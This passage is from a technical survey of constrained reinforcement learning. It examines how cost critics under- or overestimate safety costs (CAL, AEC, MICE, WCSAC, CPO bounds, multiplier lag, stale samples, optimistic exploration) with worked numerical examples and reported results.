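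Another remedy is to let one critic choose the action and a second, independent critic evaluate it. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt introduced this idea for rewards and showed that it can underestimate the best achievable value. For costs, the method can correspondingly overestimate the lowest achievable cost, but this is not an error for a cost limit, which applies to the actions the robot actually takes. In the earlier example with true costs of 5 and 8, the second critic's average prediction would be 5.75, exactly the average cost of those actions. Independent critics are difficult to obtain, however. Gao and colleagues point out that using a delayed copy of the same network as the second critic gains little in actor-critic methods, because the policy changes so slowly that the two networks stay similar.

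Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, did the opposite and used the lower of two cost critics. Their agent has a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which minimises cost. Before each action, the agent uses a learned model of the game to simulate 512 short futures under the task policy. It adds the lower of the two critics' estimates at the end of each future to account for later costs. If fewer than 99% of the futures look safe, the backup policy acts instead.

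They chose the lower of the two critics' estimates to keep overestimated costs from making the agent too cautious. This is less risky than it would be in SAC-Lag, because the task policy trains on reward alone and so no actor minimises the critics. The middle column of the table therefore applies, where the mean is already correct and the lower estimate is 1 too low. An estimate that is too low can cause a shield not to intervene when it should.

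| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield evidently helped, although there was only one training run per game and setting. Both shielded agents used the lower estimate, so the experiment did not compare it with the higher one. The mean or the higher estimate would probably have triggered the backup policy more often, with fewer violations and perhaps lower scores.

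### Adding a margin for disagreement

Wu and colleagues generalise the higher-of-two rule in a method called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. It trains four to six cost critics that differ only in their initial weights, and uses

U(s,a) = mean of the critics' predictions + k × their standard deviation

Suppose the true discounted cost is 2.7, the limit is 2.5, and six critics predict 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. Their mean is 2.4, which is below the limit, so using it would wrongly lower λ. Their standard deviation is 0.26, so adding k = 0.5 standard deviations to the mean gives 2.53. This is still below the true cost but above the limit, so λ correctly rises. With k = 2, the estimate would be 2.92.

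CAL uses U to train the actor and update λ. Each critic still bootstraps from its own prediction for the current policy's next action. The margin therefore does not accumulate from step to step, but it also does not correct an underestimate already in the critics' targets.

A margin alone can leave the policy well inside the limit. CAL therefore adds a quadratic penalty, known as an augmented Lagrangian, that replaces λ in the actor's update with

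λ̃ = max(0, λ + w(U − d))

where w is a fixed weight and U is now an average over states. With λ = 0.5, w = 10 and d = 2.5, an estimate of 2.6 immediately raises the effective weight to 1.5, while an estimate of 2.46 lowers it to 0.1. The actor no longer has to wait for λ to adjust in small steps, so the policy oscillates less. It then collects more data in the same region, the critics begin to agree there, and the margin shrinks. In the two tasks that Wu and colleagues plotted, the standard deviation decayed towards zero and U approached the measured cost.

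They also removed each part in turn. With k = 0, which leaves the plain mean of the ensemble, the agent violated its constraint much more often, and on two of the three tasks it never learned a policy within the limit. This agrees with the small example, where averaging corrected only a quarter of the bias. Increasing k generally reduced cost, but setting it too high also reduced reward. With w = 0, both reward and cost oscillated severely, while a very large w slowed the improvement in reward.

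On the full set of benchmarks, CAL earned about as much reward as the best on-policy method on each task, using at most 500,000 training steps compared with 5 million for the on-policy methods. Most tasks used k = 0.5, but one needed 0.8, and w ranged from 10 to 1,000. In the example with two critics, k = 0.75 makes the average estimate exactly right, but a different error distribution would require a different value. A designer can find a good k by testing policies in a simulator, but that is harder when every test risks real harm.

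The standard deviation also measures how much the critics disagree, not how wrong they are. In one task with infrequent costs, U did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the values being harder to learn when costs are infrequent. Critics that have seen few costs can all predict values near zero, and because they agree, the margin is small when it most needs to be large.

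### The advertising trial

CAL's largest test was on the advertising platform that updated its bidding policy weekly. Advertisers set a target return on their spending, and the policy is meant to maximise total payments to the platform while meeting each advertiser's target. The four-week trial collected 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. Advertisers switched between the competing policies, which made the comparison fairer.

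The table gives the percentage of violations in each week. The payments are in normalised units.

| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Payments in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 30.55 | 23.04 | 18.15 | 17.26 | 226 |
| CUP | 31.86 | 22.63 | 20.88 | 19.50 | 96 |
| CVPO | 31.66 | 23.44 | 21.38 | 20.52 | 51 |
| WCSAC | 30.43 | 25.51 | 22.57 | 22.70 | 26 |
| SAC-PIDLag | 32.30 | 25.77 | 23.12 | 23.07 | 58 |

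CUP is an on-policy method that projects each new policy back towards the constraint. CVPO is an off-policy method that computes an intermediate policy within the constraint and then trains the actor to imitate it. SAC-PIDLag is SAC-Lag with the multiplier update of Stooke and colleagues.

CAL had the fewest violations in the last two weeks and the highest payments in all four. By the end, however, its violation rate was only about two percentage points lower than CUP's and, at 17%, still too high to satisfy the constraint. CAL's payments also fell by two thirds, from 656 in the first week to 226 in the fourth.

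The trial is good evidence that CAL as a whole works better than its competitors when updates are rare. It is weaker evidence about the margin, because it included no version with k = 0 and no measurement of the critics' error. The trial also constrained a ratio of revenue to payments rather than a sum of non-negative costs.

### Margins for bad luck

WCSAC, which had the lowest violation rate in the first week of the advertising trial, uses a different kind of margin. It replaces the expected cost in SAC-Lag with the average cost of the worst outcomes, which is the worst 10% at the setting Wu and colleagues used.

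If episode costs are normally distributed with mean 27 and standard deviation 15, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is 27 + 1.755 × 15, or about 53. To bring that average below 25, the robot would have to reduce both its mean cost and the variation between episodes. This is stricter than a limit on expected cost, and it suits a designer who worries about rare severe episodes.

WCSAC's tail estimate does not directly correct a biased critic. If the critic underestimates the mean cost by 3, the tail estimate is also 3 too low, although the margin added to the mean may be large enough to hide the error. That margin depends on the standard deviation of the outcomes themselves, which remains even if the critic is perfect, so the policy keeps giving up reward. CAL instead uses the standard deviation between critics, which can shrink to zero as data accumulate.

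WCSAC also has to learn the variance by bootstrapping, which Wu and colleagues found less stable than taking the variance of an ensemble. In the third week of the advertising trial, WCSAC's payments fell to 0 while its violation rate was still 22.57%, so a method can evidently lose nearly all its reward and still be unsafe.

### Setting the margin from measured costs

An algorithm can run the current policy, measure the critic's error and adjust the correction, instead of using a fixed margin. Zhang and colleagues do this with Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC), where C is their name for the cost value. AEC trains N cost critics and uses an integer K to decide which predictions enter the bootstrapped target. The target leaves out the K lowest predictions if K is positive, or the |K| highest if K is negative, and averages the remaining N − |K|.

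With two critics, the settings −1, 0 and 1 give the lower estimate, the mean and the higher estimate. In the earlier example, where the actor chooses the lowest estimate, these are 3.25, 4.25 and 5.25. More critics allow finer adjustments. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected estimate rises with K when the actions have equal true values and the errors are uniformly distributed.

To set K, AEC runs a test trajectory with the current policy and compares the critics' predictions with the discounted costs that follow. A controller then changes K to reduce the average difference. Unlike CAL's margin, this correction can also lower an estimate that is too high.

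AEC also changes the λ update. It stores each episode's initial state separately and uses the cost critic to evaluate the current policy's action there, instead of averaging the critic over replayed states. When Zhang and colleagues removed this part, cost was well below the limit on one task and well above it on another. Some apparent bias in λ therefore comes from averaging over the wrong states, and no ensemble can correct that bias. CAL's published pseudocode uses replayed states for this update.

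The version of AEC built on SAC kept its average cost below the limit on each of nine robotics tasks. On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, it achieved a reward of 3,636 with a cost of 48 against a limit of 50, while the best of five on-policy methods achieved a reward of 763. Another version, built on critics that predict a distribution of costs, exceeded the limit on four tasks, by at most 12%. Replacing the adaptive target with a plain average of the same critics made learning less stable on the two tasks tested.

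AEC requires extra test runs, which can themselves cause harm outside a simulator. It also uses a single K for the whole environment. If the critic's estimates are too low near hazards and too high elsewhere, the average error may be close to zero, and AEC will correct neither error.

### Remembering where the costs were

Gao and colleagues instead raise the estimate near known dangers. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It then adds an artificial cost m to any state that resembles them:

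m = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) )

The sum covers the ten nearest stored states, l is the distance to each after a random projection into fewer dimensions, and ξ is 0.001. If all ten are at distance 0, m is 3.16. At distance 0.1 it is 0.95, and at distance 1 it is 0.1. MICE normalises m, multiplies it by an adjustable weight β, and adds the result to the observed cost in the critic's target.

After each update, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with a reference value. β rises if the estimate is too low and falls if it is too high. The paper calls the reference the optimal cost value. Taken literally, that means the lowest achievable cost, which would be the wrong reference for a cost limit. At the junction in the previous section, the lowest achievable cost is 0 and the current policy's cost is 4. An estimate of 3 would be too high compared with 0, so β would fall, even though the estimate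 is below the policy's cost.

In practice, Gao and colleagues do not know the optimal value, so they compute the reference from episodes of the current policy. This reference is 4, so β correctly rises, and the practical algorithm is therefore better than its description. The convergence theorem has the same problem as the description. According to the theorem, the critic reaches the optimal value, but the update uses the policy's next action without taking a minimum, so for a fixed policy it converges to that policy's own cost.

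The formula for β also contains a factor γⁿ, where n counts the updates. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500. It guarantees that the artificial cost eventually disappears, as the convergence proof requires. But the factor depends only on the number of updates, so the artificial cost disappears even if the actor is still producing new underestimates.

Over six runs on each of eight tasks, MICE violated the constraint less than the other methods and earned similar or higher reward. Its critic's error approached zero when measured against 1,000 episodes. On the two tasks where Gao and colleagues compared MICE with using the higher of two critics' estimates, MICE was more accurate and satisfied the constraint better.

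Another experiment replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and the agent violated its constraint more often with 5 than with 3. The location of the extra cost evidently matters, because a constant makes the whole environment look more dangerous without helping the actor avoid hazards.

MICE's memory contains only dangers that the agent has already encountered, which is a serious drawback if a single encounter is unacceptable. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as autonomous driving. Searching the memory also takes time in proportion to its size. While β is positive, the artificial cost counts towards the limit, so the policy can incur less real cost before reaching it.

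### Is a high estimate any better?

A deliberately high estimate replaces one bias with another, so it may seem like a poor solution if the aim is to estimate the executed policy's cost accurately. The junction from the previous section illustrates the trade-off. The detour earns a reward of 6 at no cost, the shortcut earns 10 at a cost of 8, and the cost limit is 3.

| Error in the cost estimate | True cost reached | Reward | Within the limit? |
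|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too low | 4 | 8 | No |
| None | 3 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 1 too high | 2 | 7 | Yes |

The two errors change the reward by the same amount, but only the underestimate breaks the limit. If the limit is a real safety requirement, accepting the lower reward from an overestimate is reasonable. If it is a rough preference, an accurate estimate that is sometimes slightly too low may be the better choice.

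This defence works only if the estimate is too high by the same amount everywhere. A margin based on disagreement is largest for unfamiliar actions, including safe ones. The robot then avoids these actions, collects no data about them, and cannot learn which are safe. An underestimate at least leads the robot to try the action and collect data that corrects the estimate, though the robot causes harm in the process. Gao and colleagues note that avoiding unfamiliar actions has one advantage, since overestimates spread less through bootstrapping when the policy seldom chooses those actions.

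A high estimate is therefore most defensible when it is temporary and checked against the current policy's measured cost. CAL's margin can shrink as the robot gathers data near its current policy, but with a fixed dataset the robot cannot gather that data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the same ensemble margin to a fixed dataset, even though this narrows the choice of policies.

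## Keeping the cost estimate current while the policy changes

Even an unbiased cost critic can be wrong after one policy update, because its estimates still describe the previous policy. The new policy takes different actions in familiar states, and those actions lead to states the old policy seldom visited. Data from the old policy therefore contain little information about the states where the new policy may incur most of its cost.

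### What an update does to the cost

The advantage A_c^π(s,a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s once, instead of following π. It equals Q_c^π(s,a) minus the average of Q_c^π over π's own actions. The performance difference identity, which Achiam and colleagues use as their starting point, gives the cost of a new policy π′ in terms of the old policy's advantages:

J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_c^π(s,a) ], with states and actions from π′

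The expectation is a discounted average over steps, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) turns it into a total. The identity is exact however much the two policies differ. *CSPO* (2026) applies it to the reward and to each cost, as a common basis for primal-dual and trust-region methods. But the average is over the states that the new policy visits, so an algorithm would have to run that policy before checking whether it is safe.

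Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) avoids this by averaging over the old policy's states instead:

L(π′) = J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A_c^π(s,a) ], with states from π and actions from π′

This is a first-order surrogate. It equals the true cost at π′ = π and has the same slope there, so it is accurate for very small changes to the policy.

For larger changes, the estimate can be far off. Suppose a robot works in a building with one hazardous room. The old policy enters the room in 1% of episodes and incurs a cost of 1 there. The new policy enters in 30% of episodes and incurs a cost of 10 because it moves less carefully inside. For simplicity, γ = 1, so costs add up over the episode.

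| Contribution | Surrogate | Exact identity |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entering more often | 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 | 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 |
| Costlier behaviour inside | 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 | 0.30 × 9 = 2.70 |
| Total | 0.39 | 3.00 |

The surrogate is calculated with the old cost of 1 for the extra entries, and it applies the extra cost per entry to only 1% of episodes. It therefore omits 2.61, the increase in entry rate (0.29) times the increase in cost per entry (9). With a cost limit of 1, an algorithm that relied on the surrogate would accept a policy with three times the permitted cost.

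The error shrinks quickly if the policy moves only part of the way.

| Part of the change made | Surrogate | True cost | Share of the increase missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 | 3.00 | 87% |
| A tenth | 0.048 | 0.074 | 41% |
| A hundredth | 0.0138 | 0.0141 | 6% |

If both changes are ten times smaller, the missing product is a hundred times smaller. If the robot makes the full change in ten equal steps and measures its cost again after each one, every surrogate is off by 0.026. Without the new measurements, the small steps would add up to the same error of 2.61.

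Measuring the cost again requires enough data. In 100 episodes of the old policy, there is a 37% chance that the robot never enters the room, in which case the data contain none of the costs incurred there. Retraining the critic for the new policy is difficult for the same reason. An exact critic of the new policy, averaged over starting states, would give the correct cost of 3, but it would first have to learn the cost of careless movement in a room that the data barely cover.

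### CPO's bound

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be:

J_c(π′) ≤ L(π′) + 2γε/(1 − γ)² × D

D is the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over the states the old policy visits. In each state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. In the room example, ε is 9.

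CPO picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward, subject to two conditions. The surrogate cost must be within the limit d, and the average KL divergence from the old policy, another measure of the difference between probability distributions, must be at most δ. This second condition defines the trust region. Since total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, the bound becomes

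J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is correct but uninformative. To reduce the term to 2.5, the discounted equivalent of 25 unsafe steps, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Fixing ε at 1 makes CPO's bound look somewhat looser than it is, because ε also shrinks as the policies become more alike. But even at ε = 0.01, the term is 14, more than five times the converted limit. Because ε is a maximum over states, a sharp change of behaviour in one state is enough to keep it large. The term also grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so *ACPO* (2023) derives separate bounds for problems with a limit on long-run average cost.

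Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does guarantee the constraint is satisfied, by adding a penalty for policy change to the predicted cost. They don't use it because the penalty is so large when γ is close to 1 that the steps might be very small. CPO uses the trust region without this penalty.

The trust region doesn't exclude the room example either, because δ limits the KL divergence averaged over states. At the entrance, changing the probability of entering from 1% to 30% gives a KL divergence of 0.78, far above δ = 0.01. But with γ = 0.99, the first step of an episode has a weight of only 0.01, so a decision made there contributes 0.0078 to the average. The room itself has a weight of about 0.0001 because the old policy seldom enters it. If the old policy moved carelessly there once in a thousand visits and the new one always does, that adds 0.0007. If nothing else changes,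 the total is about 0.0085, which is within the limit.

This is close to a worst case, because a neural network is unlikely to change in only two places. Still, safety costs tend to come from rare dangerous states, and an average over the states the old policy visits gives those almost no weight.

### What trust regions still do in practice

CPO's main benefit comes from combining small steps with new trajectories collected from the current policy at each iteration. The surrogate therefore starts from a recent measurement of J_c, and if the last update overshot the limit, the next batch of data will probably show it. When no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

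CPO also has a line search, which shortens a proposed step until the estimated constraints hold. This corrects errors from the linear approximations that CPO uses to solve its problem quickly. But the line search uses the old policy's data, so in the room example it would check the 0.39 rather than the 3.00.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered objects. In the two simplest tasks, cost followed the limit almost exactly. They also compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region but changed its multiplier λ gradually. With a simulated four-legged robot, the primal-dual method kept cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Cost then rose faster than λ could. CPO avoids this lag in the multiplier because it computes its multipliers from scratch at every update.

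For most tasks, the cost also included a safety margin equal to a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. The margin made up for almost all of CPO's remaining approximation error, although CPO came close to satisfying the constraints without it.

Ray and colleagues later found that CPO failed to satisfy its constraints in Safety Gym. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, attribute such failures to inaccurate cost estimates in uncertain environments. Their method keeps the old-policy surrogate but changes the recovery step. When the policy exceeds the cost limit, the method reduces cost as far as it can without lowering predicted reward. If no such update reaches the permitted region, it chooses the update that does so with the smallest loss of reward. This gives up less reward than CPO's recovery step, but the method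 still predicts reward and cost from states the old policy visited.

The surrogate also inherits errors from the critic that supplies its advantages. Gao and colleagues found that CPO's critic underestimates cost, and a small trust region does not correct that. But the approach remains in use. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) samples its surrogates entirely from the current policy before updating it.

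Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a new surrogate at each iteration and average it with the earlier ones. Each new surrogate may come from a single trajectory, so averaging reduces noise, but it also keeps old information in use. If each new surrogate has a weight of 0.1, surrogates more than ten iterations old still make up 35% of the average. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy parameters converge to a stationary point, but convergence at the end of training doesn't make the estimate current before then.

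### Learning at different speeds

Most primal-dual methods update the critic, the actor and the multiplier λ a little at a time, without pausing to re-evaluate the policy. Convergence theory relies on their relative speeds. The critic usually learns fastest, the actor more slowly and λ slowest. Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) explain in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* that, with this separation, the critic can be updated as if the policy were almost fixed, and the actor as if the critic had already converged. Changing λ slowly likewise gives the actor time to adapt to one penalty before the penalty changes.

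How far the cost estimate lags depends on how fast the actor changes relative to the critic. Suppose the true cost of the policy rises by r at each update, and the critic closes a fraction α of the gap between its estimate and the truth. The estimate then settles at r/α below the true cost. With r = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 too low. If the actor changes ten times as fast, the estimate is 1 too low. In the theory, the ratio of actor speed to critic speed shrinks towards zero during training, so the lag disappears. With fixed learning rates, some lag remains as long as the policy's cost keeps changing.

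The effect on the constraint follows from the multiplier update, which adds η(Ĵ_c − d) to λ each time. Starting from λ = 0 and adding up K updates gives

average of (J_c − d) ≤ λ_K/(ηK) + average of (J_c − Ĵ_c)

If λ has reached 5 after 10,000 updates with η = 0.001, the first term is 0.5, and it keeps shrinking with further updates as long as λ stays bounded. The second term is the average underestimate, which more training may not reduce. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the average violation similarly, by adding and subtracting the true cost in the multiplier update.

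This average can make a lagging critic look harmless. The critic's estimate is too low while cost rises and too high while cost falls, so the errors largely cancel over a full oscillation. But individual policies still exceed the limit as cost rises, and somebody may deploy one of them.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the multiplier also retains old errors, because gradient updates accumulate them. If the cost estimate is 3 too low for 1,000 updates with η = 0.001, λ ends up 3 too low, unless it reaches zero first. It stays too low even after the critic's estimate has become accurate.

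### Critic-actor methods

Critic-actor methods reverse the first two speeds, so the actor learns faster than the critic. The standard order approximates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. The reversed order approximates value iteration, in which the policy adapts immediately to the current estimates and the estimates improve gradually. The reversed order seems like a bad choice for enforcing a safety limit because the critic lags behind the policy by design.

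The constrained algorithm of Panda and Bhatnagar avoids the problem because its multiplier does not use the critic. Their critic learns only a combined value, reward minus penalised cost. For the constraint, the algorithm keeps a running average U of the observed costs and updates it at the actor's speed:

U ← U + a(c − U)

The multiplier λ then rises or falls with the gap between U and the limit. The running average includes costs from earlier policies, so it too lags while the actor is changing. But λ changes much more slowly than the actor or the average, so both have time to settle before it changes much.

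With the step sizes that give the best convergence rate, and ignoring constant factors, the actor is only 3.7 times as fast as the critic after a million steps, so the reversal is mild. The critic is by then 1,000 times as fast as λ, and this large separation protects the constraint.

Panda and Bhatnagar compared six constrained algorithms on three Safety Gym tasks, with ten runs each and a limit of 0.2 on average cost. All six eventually satisfied the limit in two tasks. In the third, only a natural actor-critic algorithm, which uses the standard order, missed it. Reversing the speeds evidently did not make the constraint harder to satisfy here, but three tasks are too few to show which order is safer.

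### Setting the multiplier from recent episodes

The same idea works with off-policy methods, which reuse old data. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train their reward and cost critics on the whole replay buffer but update the multiplier λ using only the average cost from the last training epoch. They do this because they want the limit to apply in the states the agent currently visits. As with the episode averages of Li and colleagues, critic errors then affect λ only through their effect on the actor.

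They tested the method in Safety Gym, with a cost limit of half that of an agent trained without regard to safety. It reached the limit and earned more reward than constrained versions of SAC and TD3 in every environment. Those two methods also reached the limit, and the comparison is mainly between ways of updating the policy, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using recent costs. Reward rose sharply at first while λ was still low, then dipped as λ increased. Using measured costs doesn't prevent violations early in training, because the agent has to incur those costs before λ can increase.

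Recent costs are also noisy. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise but includes older costs. The table assumes that single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 15 and that the true mean rises by 0.1 per episode.

| Episodes averaged | Standard error | Lag behind the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.95 |

If the true cost is now 27 and the limit is 25, the 100-episode average is centred on about 22, so λ will almost certainly fall when it should rise. The ten-episode average is centred on 26.6 but is often below 25 by chance. A short average with a small step size is usually better for updating λ, because random errors largely cancel over many updates, while the lag persists until the cost stops rising.

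Chance errors in the cost estimate cancel less if the algorithm reuses the same measurement. Markowitz and colleagues update λ at every time step, so many successive updates use nearly the same epoch of costs, and a chance error in that epoch pushes λ in the same direction each time.

Other methods combine old data with smoothing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains with SAC and sets λ from a moving average of minibatch cost estimates. The averaging steadies λ but makes it lag behind the estimates, which may also contain errors.

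In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raises λ by 0.01 after an episode that violates the constraint and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise. This rule responds quickly, but it controls the median cost instead of the mean, because λ stops drifting when half of the episodes violate the constraint. For example, a robot that incurs a cost of 500 in every tenth episode and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 50. If the limit were 25, the mean would be twice the limit, but λ would still fall after nine episodes out of ten.

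To shorten the delay, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) adds a second term to the multiplier update. The term is based on danger scores from a vision-language model, so λ can rise before many collisions have occurred. It sped up early training, but λ now stops moving when the two terms cancel, which may happen at a cost above or below d. The paper's convergence sketch therefore has to assume that the danger scores are consistent with the true cost.

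Better controllers for λ address a different delay, the lag in λ's response to the cost estimate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces oscillation by estimating disturbances to the cost and compensating for them. Such a controller can't detect whether the estimate describes the current policy.

### Stale samples in language-model training

Large language models have a similar problem during fine-tuning. Generating responses takes most of the time, so many systems generate and train in parallel, and the model learns from responses that earlier versions wrote. *COPC* (2026) identifies a problem it calls advantage staleness, in which an algorithm can reweight a token to match the current model's probabilities while the token's advantage still reflects how the old model would have continued. In the room example, this is like using the new frequency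 of entry with the old behaviour inside.

Very old samples can also undermine a trust region by centring it on an outdated policy, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The AReaL system avoids this by using one policy to correct for the data's origin and another as the centre of the region.

Stale samples have had mixed effects on learning. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), older samples slowed early progress in mathematical reasoning. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), stale responses still supported strong early learning but later caused instability. These experiments measured task performance, so they don't show how much stale samples raise safety costs under a limit.

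If the limit is 2% unsafe responses and the rate has risen from 1% to 3% since the model generated its training samples, an update based on those samples will lower λ when it should raise it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that λ behaved as intended, rising while the model's cost exceeded the threshold and falling once the cost was below it.

### How running the policy exposes underestimates

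Fresh data also tend to correct underestimates of cost first, because the agent chooses actions whose cost it underestimates. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) bases its training procedure on this effect.

C-MCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many sequences of actions and extending the promising ones. The planner needs a fast simulator, which may be inaccurate, so a safety critic learns costs in advance from a slower, more accurate one. During planning, the method adds the cost so far to the critic's prediction of the remaining cost and discards any branch whose total exceeds the limit.

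Training alternates between collecting data and fitting a new set of critics. If a critic overestimates the cost of an action, the planner discards the branch, which is safe but may lose reward. If it underestimates the cost, the planner may take the action in the accurate simulator and incur the true cost, which is recorded and used to train the next critics. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that repeating this process eventually removes the underestimates that lead to violations.

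The argument is a proof sketch. It assumes that correcting one estimate does not create a new underestimate elsewhere, which is not guaranteed with a neural network. The procedure also requires a simulator in which violations do no harm.

The data come from policies with several values of λ, and the critics use SARSA targets, so some records overstate the final policy's cost and others understate it. Parthasarathy and colleagues considered giving more weight to data from values of λ close to the final one. They found that using several critics and always planning with the latest set was enough, though this may have required collecting more data.

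In one experiment, critics trained with a short planning horizon learned the costs of a weaker planner than the one deployed, and the deployed agent violated its limit. Critics trained with a longer horizon allowed the agent to operate closer to the limit.

Another experiment varied how much the critics could disagree before C-MCTS ignored their prediction. An action with no trusted prediction stays available. With a strict threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most predictions and exceeded the cost limit, but it stayed within the limit with a threshold of 0.5.

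The main tests used a simulated rover that collects rocks and incurs a cost each time it measures one. On a medium-sized map, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with about 1,000 planning iterations, while an earlier method that adjusts λ during planning earned 9.8 with about a million. C-MCTS also operated closer to the cost limit with fewer violations. Its remaining errors in estimating cost are likely to be overestimates, because the planner never tries the branches it discards.

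## Exploration, averaging and other gaps between the training policy and the deployed one

An accurate, current cost estimate describes only one policy, and training often involves several. The robot may explore with one policy while it trains another. A proof may show that a sequence of policies is safe on average, but the designer may then deploy only the last one. A policy may also choose actions randomly during training and deterministically afterwards. Each of these differences can push the true cost over the limit even when the original estimate was correct.

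### Exploring with a separate policy

Avoiding uncertain actions can keep a robot from finding a safe route. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path to the goal has a cost of 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long path always has a cost of 4.

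With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which is within the limit. But the cost is 20 in its worst 5% of episodes, so an agent that limits the average cost of those episodes should take the long path. WCSAC, which enforces this kind of limit, learned to take the long path in only six of ten runs. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failures to WCSAC overestimating the long path's cost and exploring too little.

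Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains the target policy in the same way as WCSAC but collects data with a separate exploration policy. At each step, it shifts the target policy's mean action towards a higher value of

Q_r⁺ − λ̄ Q_c⁻

Q_r⁺ is the mean of the reward critics' predictions plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Q_c⁻ is a similar estimate of the worst-case cost, with the standard deviation subtracted. CAL uses disagreement between critics to raise the estimated cost of uncertain actions, whereas ORAC's exploration policy uses it to lower that estimate.

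The weight is λ̄ = max(0, λ + Q_c⁻ − d), so exploration emphasizes reward more while the optimistic cost Q_c⁻ is below the limit d. For example, if λ = 1, d = 2.5 and Q_c⁻ = 1.9, the weight is 0.4.

ORAC shifts the mean of the action distribution by δ standard deviations. In the experiments, δ started at 4 and fell steadily to 0. Early in training, the robot therefore often took actions that the target policy would almost never choose. The cost critics still bootstrap from the target policy, so they do not estimate the total cost of exploring.

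ORAC found the long path in all ten runs. With a guard in only 10% of episodes, it succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three. In a navigation task with moving obstacles and a cost limit of 10, the average cost over the worst half of test episodes was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. These are costs of the trained target policy, and McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

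### Limiting the cost of exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, which changes both the direction and the length of the exploratory shift to try to keep exploration within the cost limit as well.

While the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher optimistic reward. Above the limit, it starts with the direction g_r − λg_c, where g_r and g_c are the gradients of the reward and cost estimates with respect to the action. This direction can still increase cost. Suppose that one unit of speed adds 4 to reward and 1 to cost, while one unit of steering adds 1 to reward and nothing to cost. With λ = 1 and equal action noise in both dimensions, the combined direction has three units of speed for every unit of steering, so a robot already over its cost limit would speed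 up.

COX-Q replaces this with the closest direction that neither raises predicted cost nor lowers predicted reward. In the example, only the steering remains.

The length of the shift depends on the critics' mean cost prediction. If the prediction is 2.1, the limit is 2.5 and a full shift would raise the prediction to 2.9, COX-Q makes half the shift. If the prediction is already above the limit and the shift would raise it further, the robot doesn't explore in that direction.

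This check uses the cost of taking one exploratory action and then following the target policy, but the robot may explore again at later steps. Suppose the target policy costs 2.0, each exploratory action adds 0.01, and the limit is 2.5. Every check compares about 2.01 with the limit and permits the action. With γ = 0.99, exploring at every step adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by the performance difference identity, so the exploration policy costs 3.0 and exceeds the limit.

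COX-Q has a second control that can correct this. It lowers the maximum shift when recently recorded costs exceed the limit and raises it when they are below the limit. Li and colleagues introduce this control to stop the shift from alternating between opposite directions near the optimum. It also responds to the cost of the exploration policy, but only after the robot has incurred that cost.

### Truncated quantile critics

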